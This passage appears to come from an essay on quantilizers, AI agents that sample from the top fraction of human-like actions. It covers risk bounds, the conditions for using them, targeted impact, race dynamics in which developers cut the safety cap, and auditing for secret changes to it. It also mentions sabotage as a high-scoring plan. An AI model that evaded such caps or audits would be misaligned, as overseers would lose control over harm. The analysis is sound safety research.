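If the base distribution fixes a bug in at least a tenth of its attempts and the tests are reliable, a 10 percent quantilizer always returns a working fix. A rival can't improve on that success rate, so it has to compete on price, speed or harder bugs. If the quantilizer's extra draws add 9 cents to the price of a \$50 fix, the customer will hardly notice.

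The customer might even save money by using the quantilizer. Suppose the rival's agent destroys \$100,000 of data once in 100,000 tasks, which costs \$1 per task on average. If the quantilizer's base distribution does this once in 100 million tasks, a 10 percent quantilizer does it at most ten times as often, or once in 10 million tasks. The average cost is then no more than one cent per task.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem* defends a similarly modest standard for advanced AI in general. Under this standard, people must, among other things, become able to get a significant portion of the benefits from some superintelligent agents. They don't have to learn to build systems to which they would happily give almost unlimited power. In the earlier workload example, the 10 percent quantilizer completed about 75 of 100 tasks, which is a significant portion, though an unrestricted system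 might complete them all.

### One task that makes rivals less dangerous

Taylor ended her 2015 post with some open questions. One was how an organization with access to superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Her example was shutting down rogue AI projects. She wanted to know what capabilities this would take, so that researchers could see whether a conservative agent could provide them.

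One participant in a discussion of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* expects that the first general AI, restrained by soft optimization, will have to help people solve alignment more permanently before they build something more powerful. Carey thought it would be nice if quantilizing suited some tasks of this importance, but he said the question was unsettled and needed experiments.

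A task that needs only one success is much easier if the system can keep trying. Let p be the base distribution's success rate and r its rate of catastrophe. If q is at least p, and the score ranks successes first, a quantilizer takes q/p attempts on average to succeed. Each attempt leads to a catastrophe with probability at most r/q. The expected number of catastrophes over the whole effort is then at most

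$$\frac{q}{p} \times \frac{r}{q} = \frac{r}{p}$$

and q has cancelled out. The table gives the result when the base succeeds once in a thousand attempts and causes a catastrophe once in a billion.

| q | Average attempts until success | Ceiling on expected catastrophes | Expected catastrophes if harm is unrelated to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
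| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

A 10 percent quantilizer is strong enough for this task if the organization can make about a hundred attempts. In the worst case, though, this is no safer than one attempt with a smaller q, because the hundred safer attempts together have the same ceiling on harm as the single riskier one. If harm is unrelated to the score, the smaller q is safer because it needs fewer attempts.

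A system that needs many attempts to succeed may be too slow to compete. If each attempt takes a month, a hundred take more than eight years, and a rival might finish a dangerous system in that time. Some tasks also allow only one try. A failed attempt to shut down a hostile AI project would probably warn its owners, so the quantilizer would have only a single attempt with a 1 percent chance of success. Failed attempts matter less in alignment research, although somebody has to recognise a correct answer.

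### Carey's conditions

Carey lists four conditions that a task should meet before designers choose a quantilizer for it. He takes the first three from Taylor's work.

A quantilizer is good enough for a task only if doing better than a human demonstrator by a small factor, 1/q, is enough. Choosing conditions for a chemical reaction meets this condition if experienced chemists get an acceptable yield at least one time in ten, since a 10 percent quantilizer with a good ranking would then always get one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a task that does not meet it, the strawberry problem, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate and do nothing else. Nobody can do this with current technology, so ten times the human success rate is still zero.

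The designers must also have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. Packing boxes in a warehouse probably meets this condition. The score might count only boxes packed, but the people who demonstrate the job rarely crush the contents. Approving loans could fail to meet it if the score counts only repayments and the loan officers routinely turn away good applicants from poor neighbourhoods, because neither the score nor the demonstrations would steer the system away from that harm.

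The third condition is that the system must not reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody is measuring. Sorting invoices meets this condition because nobody expects a breakthrough from it, but choosing experiments for a laboratory might not. Suppose one experiment in a thousand is an odd one that a scientist tries out of curiosity, and these are worth \$10 million each on average, or \$10,000 per experiment across the whole programme. If the system ranks experiments by how likely they are to produce a paper this year, a 10 percent quantilizer may discard every odd one, and its gain in papers would have to be worth more than \$10,000 per experiment to make up for the loss.

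Finally, better actions must score enough above ordinary ones to justify departing from imitation. The chemist's task meets this condition if typical conditions yield 20 percent and the top tenth yield 70 percent. Filling in a standard tax form does not meet it if 95 percent of drafts are correct and equally good. A q of 0.95 would already remove the errors, so lowering it to 0.1 would not improve the forms and could multiply the hidden harm by about ten.

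Both candidates for a decisive task have trouble meeting these conditions. Plans to shut down a rogue project would probably fail the second condition, because few people have ever demonstrated how to do it safely, and sabotage would score highly if plans were scored only on whether the project stops. Alignment research has plenty of human demonstrations, but few people can judge it well.

Imitation may be the only approach that keeps a guarantee for a fully general autonomous agent. In such cases, Carey takes some consolation in projects that would imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation and factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces that people or models can answer separately. Carey expects these systems to think faster than people but not better. That might still be enough, since an imitation of a research group that worked 50 times as fast as the original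 would do a century of its research in two years.

### Targeted impact

Designers could also try to get more performance out of a quantilizer by narrowing what counts as harm. Taylor's targeted-impact variant appears to do this, since by MIRI's account it requires low impact only within a restricted domain. For example, a system that designs new crops could be allowed to transform farming as long as it had little effect on anything else.

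Jermyn's doubt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* comes from the mathematics. The paper's passage on targeted impact ends with exactly the same condition as the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so the two algorithms seem to be the same.

A quantilizer could plausibly become good enough with the same algorithm if the hidden cost were smaller. With normally distributed scores, q = 0.1 was the best choice when the base distribution's average hidden cost was 0.047 standard deviations. Suppose 93 percent of that cost is disruption to farming, which the designers are prepared to accept. The remaining cost is about 0.0034 standard deviations, so the best q falls to about 0.01 and performance rises by 0.91 standard deviations.

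If that is the idea, Jermyn is right that it doesn't escape the tradeoff. Halving q still doubles the ceiling on harm in the protected domain, and the designers have given up a useful limit on harm to farming. Ignoring some harms gives them a one-time gain, but it is reasonable only if they can tolerate those harms.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes something similar for AI systems that must keep their overall effect on the world small. The designers of such a system leave targeted loopholes that allow one specific large effect. They can do this because they often have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want than of all the harms they want to prevent.

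It is difficult, however, to specify what belongs in the protected domain. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if effects were measured by the mass displaced. A designer has to know what people care about before deciding which effects are small, and the reason for using a quantilizer was that the designer didn't know how to write that down.

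### Why a safe setting may not last

A 10 percent quantilizer that is good enough today may not stay at 10 percent, because its operator can reduce q at any time. A rival can also drop the cap altogether. What a developer gives up to keep a system safe is often called an alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden of computing and time that slows development, and argues that competitors in a race to artificial general intelligence are choosing to minimize it. Its evidence includes major AI laboratories closing their safety teams. That seems like a fair sign of their priorities, but only indirect evidence about whether a company would remove a cap from a product that already works.

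In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm has a fixed capability and chooses its level of safety. Cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning the race, which encourages its competitors to cut safety too.

The same thing can happen when developers choose q. Suppose two developers with the same base distribution compete for a contract, and the one with the higher-scoring plan wins it and runs its system. The system causes a disaster 0.1 percent of the time if q is 0.1, and 1 percent of the time if q is 0.01. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins without causing a disaster and 0 otherwise. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff.

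| | Rival keeps q at 0.1 | Rival cuts q to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps q at 0.1 | 0.4995 | 0.0500 |
| Cuts q to 0.01 | 0.9405 | 0.4950 |

Each side does better by cutting q, whatever its rival does, so both cut it. Each still wins half the time, but a disaster is ten times as likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting even though both would be better off if neither did.

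A developer that also benefits when its rival wins safely still gains by being the first to cut q, unless it values the rival's safe win at more than about 98 percent of its own. But if the base distribution's own disaster rate were above one in 200 instead of one in 10,000, even a developer that cared only about winning would not gain by cutting q against a cautious rival. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model of two firms, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In their model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

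Experiments with people suggest that the pressure to choose unsafe development is strongest on whoever is losing. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose each round between Safe development, which advances them by 1, and Unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so always choosing Unsafe would earn an average of 13.5 points, compared with 9 for always choosing Safe. However, a company that chose Unsafe may lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe.

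None of these participants was running a quantilizer, and playing a game is very different from running a company. But the result is discouraging, because a company that keeps a cap when its rivals don't is more or less choosing to be behind. These games may also understate the problem. In a related model from *To regulate or not* (2019), only companies that ignore safety procedures risk a setback, whereas a market crash would hurt the careful ones too.

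An operator can abandon its cap gradually. Twenty-two successive cuts of 10 percent take q from 0.1 to just under 0.01. With normally distributed scores, the first cut adds about 0.05 standard deviations to the average score and raises the ceiling on hidden harm from 10 to 11.1 times the base level. A change that small is unlikely to make anyone resign in protest. One forum commenter hoped that developers would be less tempted to alter a q derived from theory than one chosen by hand.

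Some people also argue that holding back is bad for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but presents their case. Alignment research may depend on having frontier systems to study, and those systems may themselves become useful researchers, so slowing AI development could slow alignment research too. This is a better argument against pausing than against quantilizing, because a developer can train a frontier model, study it in the laboratory and still cap what it does for customers.

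Competition doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Liability, for example, can determine whether the company whose plans earn \$100,000 on average gains by cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01. The cut earns it about \$18,200 more per plan, but if the hidden damage is \$950 per plan under the base distribution, it also raises the ceiling on damage by \$85,500. In the worst case, the company loses heavily by making the cut if it pays for all the damage, but comes out ahead if it pays for less than about 21 percent.

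Customers can also reduce the pressure by asking only for results that are good enough. In a forum discussion of quantilization, one commenter compared ways of paying teachers by their students' test scores. If pay keeps rising with the scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If teachers only have to reach a pass mark, the good ones can expect to do so honestly and have less reason to cheat, though the bad ones still have a reason to. Similarly, a developer whose 10 percent quantilizer comfortably meets its customers' requirements has less reason to switch to a stronger but less safe system.

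Coordination requires developers to know what their rivals are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. But an auditor with access to the base distribution and the scores could quickly detect a secret change in q. On average, half of a 10 percent quantilizer's actions rank in the top 5 percent, but all of them do if its operator has halved q. An honest operator would produce ten in a row from the top 5 percent only about once in a thousand times. The auditor would also have to check that nobody had secretly replaced the base distribution.
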